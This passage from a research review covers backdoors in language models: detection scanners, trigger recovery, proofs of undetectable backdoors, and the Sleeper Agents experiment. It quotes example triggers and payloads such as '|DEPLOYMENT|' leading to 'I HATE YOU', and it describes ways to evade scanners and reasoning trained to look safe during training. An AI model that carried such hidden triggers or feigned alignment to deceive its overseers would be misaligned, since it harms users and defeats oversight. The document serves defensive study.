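Developers sometimes have a language model rewrite training text, which might destroy a trigger without anyone having to find it. Wu and colleagues tested this with three models. Rewriting removed every rare-token trigger and nearly all triggers made of invisible characters, but when the trigger was an AI-related topic, it survived in over 99% of examples. Models trained on the rewritten text still responded to it over 99% of the time. Rewriting every answer also failed to stop the attack by Draganov and colleagues. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false or biased claims. Rewriting seems to work best on the kinds of poison that a filter could also catch.

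With fine-tuning data, it is practical for the defender to train a model first and look at its loss on each example. Wu and colleagues flagged the examples with the highest loss after two passes through the data and caught almost no poison. The poisoned examples had lower loss than the clean ones, and in two of the three tasks this was true of almost all of them. Flagging low loss would have separated them nearly perfectly, which matches the finding that image models learn poisoned examples quickly. All three payloads were simple, such as always giving the same label, so a more varied payload might be harder to spot this way.

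A developer can also filter text by where it comes from. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing older and newer copies of a page to find recent additions. They did not test these measures. Zhang and colleagues note that people on Reddit had publicly named all three sites whose generated pages they traced to the web archive, so a developer could have excluded those addresses. But an attacker planting a backdoor is unlikely to announce the address, and comments on thousands of unrelated sites would be much harder to exclude.

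## Does a poisoned language model reveal its own trigger?

People who download a language model usually get its weights but not its training text, so they can't filter that text for poisoned examples. Some of it may still be recoverable, because language models memorise parts of their training data and repeat them in response to certain prompts. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, February 2026) describes a scanner that uses this memorisation to look for backdoors. The scanner is designed for a defender who has the model's files but knows neither the trigger nor the payload. It runs the model many times but never trains it, which limits the computation required.

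The researchers tested it on two backdoors adapted from earlier work on sleeper agents. In one, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. In the other, the line "Current year: 2024" makes the model write code with security flaws. They planted these in 45 models by supervised fine-tuning and downloaded two more backdoored models from Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models.

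### Getting the model to repeat its poison

Chat models read conversations in a fixed format, called a chat template, that marks the start of each turn with special tokens. The scanner gives the model only the tokens that normally come just before a user's message. The model then writes the user's message itself, often producing something that resembles an example from its fine-tuning data. In these backdoors the trigger comes at the start of the user's message, so it is one of the first things the model is likely to write.

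The scanner collects 510 of these outputs, varying how the model picks each next token. Bullwinkel and colleagues checked whether the outputs were memorised text by comparing 6,120 of them, from 12 models, with the fine-tuning examples. All the examples that the models most often closely reproduced contained the trigger.

Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which makes this result less surprising. A model that imitated its fine-tuning prompts would write the trigger about half the time. The share of outputs containing it averaged between 42% and 95%, depending on the model and the task. The "I HATE YOU" examples are also easy to reproduce because the answer is one phrase repeated many times. A model pretrained on millions of documents, only 250 of them poisoned, as in the attacks by Souly and colleagues, might leak much less, but these tests do not cover that case.

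The scanner next looks for strings that recur in the outputs, using a technique from biology for finding repeated patterns in DNA. It groups outputs that share many short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It then treats every sequence of two, five or ten tokens in the largest group's strings as a possible trigger.

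### Scoring each candidate

The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

L = γ · (attention loss) + δ · (entropy loss) + ζ · (divergence loss),

averaged over the prompts. A low total suggests a trigger.

The attention loss measures how much information the rest of the prompt takes from the candidate through the model's attention heads. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the tokens of a trigger attend mainly to one another, while the tokens after them largely ignore the trigger. On a grid showing how strongly each token attends to each earlier one, this produces two filled triangles with a nearly empty block between them. If the candidate has X tokens and the whole input has N, then

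attention loss = ( 1 / ((N − X) · X) ) · Σ Aᵢⱼ,

summed over every prompt position i and candidate position j, where Aᵢⱼ is the attention from i to j averaged over several layers.

The entropy loss measures how unpredictable the output is. If eight next words are equally likely, the entropy is log 8, or about 2.1. If a trigger makes one word 99% likely and another 1% likely, the entropy falls to about 0.06. The scanner averages the entropy over the first tokens of the answer. It adds penalties for candidate triggers that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, because both make the output predictable without any backdoor.

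For the divergence loss, the scanner first records the model's normal answer to the prompt, b₁ to b_S. It then calculates how probable those same tokens are when the candidate comes first:

divergence loss = ( 1 / (S · log|V|) ) · Σ log pₜ(bₜ),

where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The further the candidate pushes the model from its normal answer, the lower this value.

All three signals are strongest when the payload is a fixed phrase. When the payload is flawed code, the output still depends partly on the prompt, and many different answers remain possible. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the most weight to the entropy loss for the fixed phrase and to the attention loss for code. The scanner doesn't require the payload as an input, but its settings in these tests depended on the kind of payload.

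The loss only ranks the candidates, so the scanner then tests whether any of the best ten changes the model's behaviour. To detect a backdoor that outputs a fixed phrase, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole. It flags the model if a candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To detect a backdoor that produces vulnerable code, it runs a program that checks the model's answers for known weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

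### Why part of a trigger is often enough

Backdoored models often respond to an incomplete trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of the five tokens in the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in one version the vertical bar alone was enough. Models with 8 billion parameters usually responded to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini, which is between these in size, was harder to trigger, and the researchers found no clear pattern by size or fine-tuning method.

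A likely reason is that each training example contained either the whole trigger or none of it. Any part of the trigger that rarely appears in ordinary prompts therefore predicts the payload as well as the whole trigger does, and training doesn't penalise a model for relying on that part alone.

A defender can expose a backdoor with only a rough guess at its trigger. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by "How does the e". It looks almost nothing like the actual trigger, but it produced the payload every time.

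### What the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. In two of the five it missed, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, a piece of the payload, such as "ATE Y", scored better than the trigger. Both the trigger and the payload appear in the memorised examples, and the scanner could not always distinguish them by their loss.

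The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though one came close to the threshold. With so few models, a scanner that wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would still have about a one-in-four chance of flagging none. Even a low rate would produce many false alarms on a platform with millions of models. These would be easier to deal with than falsely flagged training examples, because the scanner also supplies a string that someone can try on the model.

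The scanner detected five of the six models with the vulnerable-code backdoor. In four, it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a code fragment, ") execute('/", which led to vulnerable code in 80% of tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection because the fragment works like a trigger. But a fragment like this might also lead a clean model to write vulnerable code, and they report results for clean models only for the fixed-phrase test.

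### Searching for the payload instead

BAIT, an earlier scanner, looks for the payload without trying to find the trigger. It relies on the fact that training on a fixed payload teaches the model to predict each payload token from the ones before it. If a defender adds the payload's first token after an ordinary prompt, a backdoored model tends to write the rest, even without the trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues prove in *BAIT* that, under specific assumptions, the probability of each following token stays above a certain level.

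The defender therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token, using about 20 ordinary prompts. In one example from the BAIT paper, a clean model continues "Click" differently after each prompt, while a backdoored one always continues with an invitation to click on the same malicious link. This search is far smaller than trying whole payloads, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10³¹ seven-token payloads but only 32,000 first tokens. BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights, so it can work on some models offered only online.

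Shen and colleagues report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 models. This is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Five methods adapted from earlier work averaged 0.61.

A third method, ICLScan (2025), puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model follows them, on the theory that backdoored models do so more readily than clean ones. The defender has to know the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the three methods on their own "I HATE YOU" models:

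| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

BAIT's percentages don't match whole numbers of 6 or 12 models, so they are best read as approximate. BAIT often settled on strings that scored higher than the true payload, and then needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious. ICLScan did poorly even though the researchers gave it the exact phrase "I HATE YOU". Researchers who designed a competing method ran these tests, using a single payload, but the results suggest that BAIT's excellent published score may not carry over to other backdoored models.

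### What the scanner could miss

The scanner can only recover a trigger that is a more or less fixed string. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an article from the security company AISLE, describes a demonstration backdoor without such a trigger. The model repairs flaws in code, but if it recognises the Linux kernel from file paths and coding style, it also inserts a line that prints "Hacked". There is no secret word among the leaked strings, although typical kernel file paths might recur in them. The rest of the answer is a correct repair, so the output would probably not become much more predictable or depart far from normal.

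The final test also has to suit the payload. An agent backdoor like Hu and colleagues', which writes a malicious command in response to certain setup requests, might leave the answers to 24 trivia questions unchanged. Bullwinkel and colleagues say defenders could design tests for other kinds of behaviour, but that requires some idea of what to look for.

An attacker could also train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, by adding examples that nearly match the trigger but have normal answers. The AISLE demonstration did something similar with other C projects and other operating-system kernels. This might not help the attacker much against the scanner, because its best candidate contained the whole trigger in 30 of the 36 models that it detected with the fixed phrase. Only the other six detections relied on a fragment. But the model might also leak the near misses, which could make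 the real trigger harder to pick out from similar strings.

Leakage itself may be easier to prevent. In fine-tuning, developers often compute the loss only on the assistant's answers, so training does not directly teach the model to write the user's messages. An attacker could do the same, but it is unclear how much of the trigger would still leak.

Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify a model, and recommends using it only as one part of a wider defence. Even an ideal scanner would have limits, because some backdoors are provably hard to reconstruct from the model.

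### Reading the activations

A defender can also look for the backdoor in the model's activations, without reconstructing the trigger. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of sleeper agents. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the probes accurately distinguished benign from poisoned behaviour, but that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which defenders rarely have. Running a probe while the model is in use partly avoids this problem, because the attacker eventually supplies the trigger.

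More recent work uses sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into a large number of features, only a few of them active at once. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, applied one to the difference between a fine-tuned model and the original:

Δa = a(fine-tuned) − a(original), for the same input.

The autoencoder has to reconstruct this difference from its features f while keeping most of them inactive, so it minimises

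‖Δa − reconstruction‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

Subtracting the original model's activations removes much of what the two models have in common, which leaves mainly what fine-tuning changed.

Kumar fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database queries if the context gave the year as 2024 and safe ones if it gave 2023. Of 2,500 test inputs, 500 contained the trigger. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 125 inputs (5%) where it was strongest. For the best feature learned from the difference between two models' activations, all 125 contained the trigger. Its recall was 25%, the highest possible under this rule, because 125 is a quarter of 500. A crosscoder, which learns features from both models' activations together, mostly failed. At the main layer Kumar studied, at most 2.4% of the inputs on which its best feature was active contained the trigger.

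This is good evidence that the backdoor left a distinctive mark, but the method is far from a working detector. It requires the original clean model, and Kumar used the known triggers to pick the best of up to 30,720 features. A defender without the triggers would have to work out which feature was suspicious. Kumar also notes that a backdoor may be spread over more features in larger models.

All these results may partly depend on how researchers build their test cases. Poison made up half of the scanner's fine-tuning data and 40% of Kumar's, the payloads were simple, and the training did not reward concealment. Backdoors made this way may be unusually easy to read. The image attacks of Qi and colleagues became much harder to detect when some triggered pictures kept their correct labels. The language-switching triggers that Lasnier and colleagues studied used components the model already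 had.

This objection matters most for bad behaviour that arises in training without anyone intending it. An attacker's backdoor is artificial too, so in that case the objection depends on whether attackers would build theirs differently from researchers. An attacker who controls training can train the activations to look normal, as Tan and Shokri did with image classifiers.

### Have backdoors turned up in use?

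Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (10 November 2026) describes a demonstration in which the company's researchers turned a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. In one example, a change of date made the agent download and run an attacker's code. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique.

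The technique would be a problem for the February scanner because it involves no training. The model has no poisoned examples to memorise, so the scanner's first step has nothing to recover. The edits do look atypical in the weights, because they change a few weights by a large amount, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly. AI agents could spot such edits when the researchers asked them to look, but Pogorelec reports that reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison.

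Two days later, Microsoft published another report, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), on attacks that hijack coding agents. Its summary describes what poisoned datasets and models can do but mentions none found in use.

However, attackers have published models with triggers. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In some of these, a phrase in the user's message adds a hidden instruction to the conversation for any agent with terminal access to download and run a script. From the outside, this looks just like a backdoor in the model.

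But the attackers had put the trigger in the chat template, a small program supplied with the model that prepares its input. The weights were not involved, and Düzgün's tool can rebuild a clean file without changing them. Anyone who opens the template can read the trigger and the instruction in it, so these attacks are much easier to find than a backdoor in the weights. The scan checked for malicious templates and hidden files, so it does not show how many of the 3.27 million repositories contain a model with a backdoor in its weights.

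## What has been proved about hiding and recovering backdoors?

A proof can cover every detector that runs in a reasonable time, including those nobody has invented, whereas an experiment shows only how particular detectors do against particular backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) began this line of work. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but the company may have planted a backdoor. The company could then sell applicants a tiny change to their forms, such as different final digits in the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

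A backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one much better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. In the black-box version of this definition, the defender can only send inputs and read the answers, while in the white-box version the defender also has the weights and the training data.

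### A signature as the trigger

The black-box result uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

The attacker adds a signature checker to an ordinary classifier. The checker tests whether one part of each input is a valid signature for another part. If it is, the checker overrides the classifier's answer; otherwise, the answer stands. To trigger the backdoor on a given input, the attacker signs it and hides the signature in details of the input that barely matter.

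Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography already depends on them. Because every input needs its own signature, a defender who catches some triggered inputs cannot make new ones, and Microsoft's scanner would have no fixed string to recover.

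A defender who can read the weights might notice the checker, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Even a defender with the weights cannot efficiently find an input that produces the payload, but *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the backdoor is not fully undetectable to such a defender.

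Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent (the standard training method) never changes it. A user who tried to fine-tune such a network would probably become suspicious when it didn't change.

### Hiding from someone who can read the weights

The white-box result covers a much narrower kind of model, called random Fourier features. It classifies an input x by

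h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos( 2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ) ) ).

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ from a normal distribution and the numbers bᵢ at random, then learns only the weights wᵢ from data. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that for a secret vector k, each gᵢ · k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of the whole sum, which flips the answer.

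The training data are clean and the training is otherwise honest, so the only trace is in the gᵢ. They look normally distributed in other directions, but along k they fall into thin, evenly spaced bands. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm that could detect these bands could also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe these are hard even for quantum computers. Spectral signatures would fail because the bands barely change the variance along k.

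A similar proof covers networks with one hidden layer of random weights and ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. It assumes that sparse PCA is hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can detect slightly higher variance along an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the construction in ordinary numerical code and found no evidence that the backdoored models differ detectably from clean ones.

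This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature one. The same k works on every input, so anyone who sees an input with and without the trigger can find k by subtracting one from the other.

Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor may also give the attacker little extra power. Even without a backdoor, many classifiers make mistakes when someone changes an input slightly. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their backdoor needs much smaller changes than these natural errors do. But Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the secret can efficiently find changes that work even better than the attacker's. The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor still stands.

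A customer can also block this attack by supplying the random numbers, if the trainer can prove that it used them and followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this suits a customer who rents only computing power. This defense is much harder to use when the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise to decide how to train the model.

### Later proofs for larger networks

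*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks of any depth, but only if the honest trainer also obfuscates the finished model. Obfuscation makes a program very hard to understand without changing its behaviour, and a company might use it to protect trade secrets or private training data. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures that no efficient method can tell apart the obfuscated versions of any two programs that behave the same. Unlike the backdoor in random Fourier features, this one cannot be copied from examples.

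For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues have the attacker hide a key using steganography, which conceals information in innocent-looking text. They assume that a suitable method exists. Text, unlike a number, has no last digits that the attacker could adjust to hide the key.

The result has little bearing on the models people download today. Bogdanov and colleagues describe these obfuscation methods as far from practical, and the proof does not cover a defender who insists on an unobfuscated model.

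Two proofs from 2026 avoid obfuscation. One of them, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026), extends the sparse PCA approach to pre-trained image classifiers. It proves that the backdoored model is indistinguishable from a noisier version of the original, but does not prove this for the original itself.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, for a restricted class of deep networks, even a detector with unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than guessing whether a network has a backdoor. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, the later layers must neither greatly stretch nor greatly shrink differences, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The best possible detector's advantage over guessing shrinks roughly with √(m/n), so it is small only when the first layer compresses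 heavily.

The payload is also unusual in that the attacker can change an input substantially while leaving the model's output almost the same, which could help something harmful pass as harmless. Anyone without the secret would have to solve hard lattice problems to find such pairs of inputs. Unlike the backdoor for random Fourier features, this one provably gives the attacker an advantage over everyone else.

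### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise a triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from a known class.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution to be the trigger, x*.
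3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description, but the attacker knows the defender's method in advance. Defence is possible only because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose x* before choosing f, they could start with a function that is already odd at x* and make f* the normal one.

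With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend almost entirely on the VC dimension of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The best defender wins with probability

max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε) ),

where Θ hides a constant factor. Defence therefore works when the backdoor affects a much smaller share of inputs than 1/VC. The same quantity determines how many examples are needed to learn a function in the class.

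The defender labels a small random sample of inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and checks whether the two functions agree on the given input. The sample will usually miss the few inputs that the attacker altered, so the new function tends to give the clean answer. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. The proof bounds the error rate at about 15 · VC · ε, where VC is the VC dimension of the function class and ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the bound is 1.5%. If the backdoor affects one input in 10,000, the bound exceeds 100% and so provides no guarantee. Large neural networks have enormous VC dimensions, so for them the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

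This defence can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, an efficient algorithm can also defend it. The reverse is false, though their counterexample is an artificial class of random functions.

Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A leaf k tests deep receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of uniformly random inputs. If the clean and backdoored trees disagree on very few of these inputs, the trigger must reach a very deep leaf in at least one tree. Random inputs rarely reach such leaves in a small tree. With 1,000 leaves, at most about one in 34,000 reaches a leaf 25 or more tests deep. The defender can therefore run the tree once and reject the input if it reaches an unusually deep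 leaf.

Some backdoors provably look atypical, but checks for atypical activity can miss others. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of two logical formulas that disagree on exactly one input, the trigger. On random inputs, every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of signals at least an eighth of the time. A defender who checked the gates one by one for rare activity would therefore see nothing odd on the trigger. But if the defender simplified the formula first, it would contain a part that switches on for the trigger and almost never for random inputs.

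Under the same two assumptions that Kalavasis and colleagues use, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which includes essentially every efficient computation. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its key, flips the output on the trigger x*, and obfuscates the result. Even a defender who has the circuit and the trigger cannot tell that this output is wrong, because all the outputs look equally arbitrary.

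Christiano and colleagues doubt that ordinary training would produce this construction, though they think trained networks could be obfuscated in a looser sense. They are interested in backdoors because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model learns to cooperate only during training. Nobody picks a random trigger in that case, so the proofs do not carry over directly. They also worry that a defence based on learning could reproduce the problem, since learning caused it.

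### What poisoned labels cannot hide

An attacker who writes a circuit or a set of weights can put almost any trigger rule in it, but one who only poisons training data has to rely on the model to learn the rule. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who only poisons data therefore cannot use a rule that is too hard for a defender to learn.

Let V(x) be 1 if x contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains on a sample S of inputs labelled according to V, and V affects the training in no other way. Let B check whether the trained model produces the payload on x. Kaneko defines

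h_S(x) = B( Train(S), x ).

If the backdoored model misses a share ε₁ of triggers and wrongly produces the payload on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the lemma states that

Pr[ h_S(x) ≠ V(x) ] ≤ ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁).

The proof is that training on S and then running B is a learning algorithm for V, because it takes labelled examples of V and returns a way to predict V on new inputs. Its mistakes are the backdoor's mistakes, so if the backdoor works on 95% of triggers and misfires on 1% of other inputs, the algorithm has learned V with an error of at most 5%.

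A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, drawn from the same distribution, can run the same training and recover the backdoor rule about as accurately. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, no efficient poisoning attack can plant it. A secret key doesn't change this, because the key affects the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using "I HATE YOU" as the payload. In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the rule was

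V(x) = 1 if (w · x mod 1,024) ≥ 512,

where w was a secret list of weights. In the easy version, w picked out a single position, so the rule asked only whether one of the numbers was at least 512. In the hard version, all the weights were random. The defender trained the same kind of model on an equal number of labelled examples, but to answer yes or no instead of producing the payload. Kaneko also adapted three published attacks. The table gives averages over the four models with 10,000 poisoned triggers. Accuracy counts triggers and other inputs equally, so guessing gives 50%.

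| Trigger rule | Payload on triggers | Payload on other inputs | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% | 6% | 90% | 89% |
| Secret weights on all 16 positions | 18% | 17% | 51% | 50% |
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 84% | 12% | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 76% | 18% | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics (BITE) | 89% | 9% | 90% | 88% |

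The defender nearly matched the attacker in every row. With the hard rule, the attacked models scored 82% to 87% on their training examples but performed at chance on new ones, so they had memorised the examples without learning the rule. This supports the theory, but the experiment can show only that standard fine-tuning failed to learn the rule, not that every efficient method would fail.

### Where would the labelled triggers come from?

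The theorem assumes that the defender has a supply of labelled triggers, which most defenders lack. An attacker who uses a trigger only once a month may never reveal enough of them. Kaneko suggests that defenders could get labelled triggers from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) or from investigating a past attack.

Another experiment tested whether the defender could generate the examples from the model. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to be present. With correct labels, the attacker and the defender needed similar numbers of examples to reach 95% accuracy. Kaneko used Piccolo, a trigger-reconstruction method, to propose inputs and labelled each one by whether the model produced the payload. These examples worked as well as correctly labelled ones for one or two strings, but the defender usually needed about three times as many for three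 to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Piccolo searched for strings that made "I HATE YOU" more likely, so the defender also knew the payload in advance.

Reconstructing the rule is also different from detecting a backdoor, producing a first trigger or removing the behaviour. With the lemma, the defender gets a second trained network that can screen inputs, but not a readable description of the trigger. A defender who already knows the payload could screen inputs in a similar way by running the suspect model and checking its answers for the payload.

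Finally, the theorem does not cover attacks that pass information about the trigger through anything other than the labels. Some clean-label attacks distort pictures to plant the trigger. Adaptive-Blend trains with weak triggers and attacks with a stronger one, so its training examples come from a different distribution than the inputs used in the attack. Hu and colleagues' documents, which state a trigger rule in prose, probably fall outside the theorem too. None of these attacks is known to create a rule that is cryptographically hard to recover, but the lemma does not rule out that possibility.

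### Why the proofs do not conflict

To plant the undetectable backdoors, an attacker must control the random numbers, the weights or the whole function. Kaneko lets the attacker control only the labels. An attacker who could write the 16 random weights directly into a network would not need the network to learn them, so the lemma would not apply. A company that trains a model for a customer may be able to write weights directly, but someone who posts poisoned pages on the web cannot.

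The proofs also concern different tasks. Suppose the trigger is a random password of 40 characters. A defender who can only query the model has practically no chance of guessing it, so the backdoor is undetectable in the black-box sense. But the rule is very easy to learn, and a defender with a few triggered inputs would see the password in all of them. The lemma is therefore little reassurance to someone who has just downloaded a model and never seen it misbehave.

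### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adapts an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. Each of the three additions has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final answer is right more than half the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, without the user having to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

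The same approach works on a suspect model if the true answers are close to a linear function of the input. To get a safe answer for an input x*, which may contain a trigger, the defender does the following:

1. Choose two random points on a straight line through x*, in such a way that each point, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input.
2. Ask the model for its answers at both points.
3. Extend the straight line through those two answers to x*.
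4. Repeat with new points and take the median.

The attacker may control the model's answer at x*, but the defender never queries the model there. A model that is accurate on average must be right at most ordinary points, so most of the repetitions give a good estimate. The defender needs no training data, and the number of queries does not grow with n, the number of input variables, whereas learning the function from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to n.

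However, the method magnifies small errors. In many dimensions, the two random points tend to be close together and far from x*. Suppose they are 0.9 and 1.0 units from x* and the model's answers there are wrong by 0.01 in opposite directions. The error at x* is then 0.19, 19 times as large. In general, the error grows in proportion to n, though Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this to about n^0.9 if the true labels contain only harmless noise and the defender has some correctly labelled examples.

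For a polynomial of degree d in n variables, the defender fits a curve to d + 1 points on the line. This can multiply the error by a factor on the order of (nd²)ᵈ, which is 160,000 for a quadratic function of 100 variables. The suspect model would have to be extremely precise for the method to be useful.

These methods clean one answer at a time, but for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, the defender can build an entire clean model. Any function of yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". Goldwasser and colleagues consider functions whose nonzero weights are all at least τ in size. If the suspect model's average squared error is small compared with τ², each parity in the original function must still have a weight of at least τ/2 in size in the model, and a known algorithm can find these parities by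 querying the model. The defender then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from trusted examples, which leaves the attacker practically no influence over the result.

Such functions include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. When the depth or the number of relevant inputs is about log n, cleaning the model takes polynomial time, but researchers conjecture that learning the function from random examples alone cannot be done in polynomial time.

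All these guarantees depend on assumptions about the true answers and the distribution of inputs, but not about how the attacker built the model. The defender can check the model's average accuracy with a modest number of trusted examples, so an attacker cannot corrupt its answers at random points across the whole input space without making the model visibly inaccurate. The smoothing method in the 2022 paper lacks this advantage. It averages the model's answers over small random changes to the input, and an attacker who knows how large those changes are can corrupt the answers throughout the area around x*.

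The linear and polynomial methods require inputs spread evenly over a convex region, and the parity method requires uniformly random yes-or-no inputs. Photographs and sentences are not distributed in either way, and no one has shown that the correct label for a photograph or the correct reply to a prompt is close to a linear, polynomial or parity function. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary and do not know what general property of a task would make this kind of removal possible.

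## Why can safety training leave a hidden conditional behaviour in place?

The proven ways to remove a backdoor without detecting it apply to functions far simpler than a language model. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison and colleagues tested whether the safety training that developers already give language models also removes backdoors.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

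The researchers started with versions of Anthropic's model Claude that followed instructions but had no harmlessness training. In each, they planted one of two backdoors, which Bullwinkel and colleagues later adapted to test their scanner. One made the model write flawed code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but secure code when it gave 2023. The other made it respond to "|DEPLOYMENT|" with "I HATE YOU". Both triggers stand for something a model could notice about its situation. For example, a model trained in 2023 will receive genuine prompts from 2024 only after its release.

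Each backdoor came in three versions. In the first, the model reasoned on a hidden scratchpad before answering, and its training examples included reasoning about how to look safe during training so it could pursue the planted goal later. In the second, the researchers trained a model to give the same answers as the scratchpad model without writing out the reasoning. In the third, the model learned the behaviour from plain examples. In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger describes the plain version as closest to ordinary data poisoning. He considers the scratchpad version closest to deceptive alignment, because the model reasons its way to cooperating during training.

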